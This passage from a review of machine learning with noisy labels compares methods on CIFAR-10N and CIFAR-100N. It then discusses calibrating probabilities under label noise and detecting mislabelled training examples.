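| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | Worst | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ResNet-34 | 92.92 | 77.69 | 76.70 | 55.50 |
| Forward correction, ResNet-34 | 93.02 | 79.79 | 76.18 | 57.01 |
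| VolMinNet, ResNet-34 | 92.14 | 80.53 | 70.61 | 57.80 |
| Co-teaching+, ResNet-34 | 92.41 | 83.26 | 70.99 | 57.88 |
| DivideMix, two ResNet-34s | 95.37 | 92.56 | 76.94 | 71.13 |
| Cross-entropy, 8-layer network or ResNet-34 | 90.44 | 61.82 | 71.44 | 49.68 |
| BQF (robust loss), same networks | 91.56 | 81.76 | 71.46 | 59.81 |
| Linear classifier, ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR images without labels | 92.54 | 87.85 | 69.88 | 57.98 |
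| Linear classifier, ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | 90.17 | 85.32 | 71.79 | 62.89 |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 | 99.25 | 95.71 | 92.85 | 83.17 |

Comparing results between papers is risky. The two cross-entropy results on Worst differ by 16 points because Hu and Ma used a smaller network and a different training procedure. Tuning also differs. Zhu and colleagues tuned on noisy labels, but they note that many leaderboard methods have hard-coded settings, which may have been chosen using clean data.

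Forward correction and VolMinNet are the methods in the table that model the noise explicitly, each by estimating a transition matrix. On Worst, they improved on cross-entropy by only two to three points, while DivideMix, which has no transition matrix, improved on it by 15. Even on the artificial labels, where a single matrix is the correct model, forward correction reached 86.9% and cross-entropy 86.7%. This suggests that the main obstacle is memorisation, which even a correct noise model doesn't prevent, rather than the poor fit of a single matrix to human errors.

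Models with a hidden true label and a richer structure have had mixed results. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Worst, CausalNL did no better than co-teaching, and CSGN beat DivideMix by only 0.6 points.

Comparing against the clean columns helps to separate resistance to noise from the quality of the features. Replacing clean labels with Worst labels lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for DivideMix and 3.5 for the DINOv2 classifier. On CIFAR-100N, the drops were 5.8 and 9.7 points. DINOv2's higher accuracy therefore comes from its features, not from greater resistance to noise. When the features come only from the CIFAR images, the noise-ignoring classifier is much more accurate than cross-entropy on Worst but clearly less accurate than DivideMix on both datasets.

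Pretraining can be combined with other methods. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that self-supervised pretraining on the same images improved accuracy on both CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Zhu and colleagues tried several robust methods on DINOv2 features. The best, a sigmoid loss, raised accuracy on Worst to 96.66%, but none beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100N. They didn't try a noise model on these features, although the one by Zhang, Tian and Li is designed for fixed features. Trying one would test the Bayesian argument more directly than any result in the table.

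### Calibrated probabilities

A noise model should have a clearer advantage when the task requires accurate probabilities. A classifier that ignores 20% symmetric noise learns to give the dog photograph a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.90, and checking it against additional labels with the same noise would not reveal the error.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows how to correct this for two classes. The method estimates each annotator's error rates with a Dawid–Skene model, then uses the same formula as Egami and Shin to convert each label into a number with the right average. For photographs like the one in the example, this changes a noisy frequency of 0.74 to (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.90.

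They first used simulated noisy labels to recalibrate classifiers trained on clean tabular data. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Before | Recalibrated on noisy labels | Recalibrated with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
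| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Ignoring the noise made calibration worse on three of the four datasets. The correction reduced the error on all of them, although a version that adjusts a single temperature increased it on MEPS. The simulated label errors follow the noise model that the correction assumes, so the conditions favour it.

Hanada and Futami also used the human labels of CIFAR-10N, merged into "animal" and "vehicle", to recalibrate CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Recalibrating on the raw labels appeared to improve calibration when measured against those labels, but worsened it when measured against the original ones. The version corrected for label noise improved it. This result is encouraging because the labelling errors are real, but workers mostly confused animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles, so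 merging the classes removes most of the noise.

Calibration may not need a full noise model. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that it requires only the average noise within each range of confidence, not a judgement about every label. Some researchers also reject the idea that disagreement between labellers is error. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and takes each label's share of the votes as the target. A correction based only on the label with the most votes cut a ResNet-50's calibration error from 4.29% to 1.57%.

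All these studies adjust an existing classifier. Few studies appear to test whether training with the true label as a hidden variable produces calibrated probabilities on human-labelled data.

### Finding the wrong labels

The posterior over the hidden label should also reveal which labels are wrong. Vahdat, and later Karakulev and colleagues, checked this for their own models, but only with artificial noise. Most tests on human labelling errors evaluate other methods of detecting wrong labels.

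In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on Worst with plain cross-entropy. After two passes over the data, the loss alone separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.980. After 40 passes, the network had memorised 99% of the wrong labels, and the AUC had fallen to 0.757. A posterior computed from the same network's predictions would deteriorate similarly, because by then the network gives nearly every recorded label a high probability.

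Li and colleagues' own detector works after the network has memorised the labels. The gradient for an example contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded label, so it shrinks as the network fits that label. Li and colleagues divide the gradient by its size, which leaves only its pattern across the weights. They compare this pattern with the average for each class, relabel the example as the closest other class, and flag it if the new label fits better. On Worst, the AUC after 40 passes was 0.965. The method found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. On CIFAR-100N, it found 45% of the wrong labels, and 96% of its flags were correct.

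Counting the labels that a network's predictions contradict can also estimate the number of errors without a noise model, but not always reliably. After two passes, the predictions contradicted 39.5% of the Worst labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong. But on clean CIFAR-100, they contradicted 8.8% of the labels, all of them correct, because the count can't distinguish a hard class from a badly labelled one.

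Among the detectors that Li and colleagues compared, confident learning is the closest to a transition matrix, because it estimates how often each recorded label occurs with each true label. It requires training four additional networks. Over 11 noisy image settings, its mean AUC was 0.969, against 0.958 for the gradient method, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But when they changed 40% of CIFAR-100 labels to a similar class, its AUC was 0.691, against 0.935 for the gradient method. Retraining without the flagged examples gave an average accuracy of 90.3% with confident learning and 90.2% with the gradient method, compared with 85.8% when the examples with the highest loss were removed.

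Most of the errors that go undetected are plausible ones. On CIFAR-100N, the gradient method found 54% of the wrong labels that named a class from a different group than the correct class, but only 28% of those from the same group.
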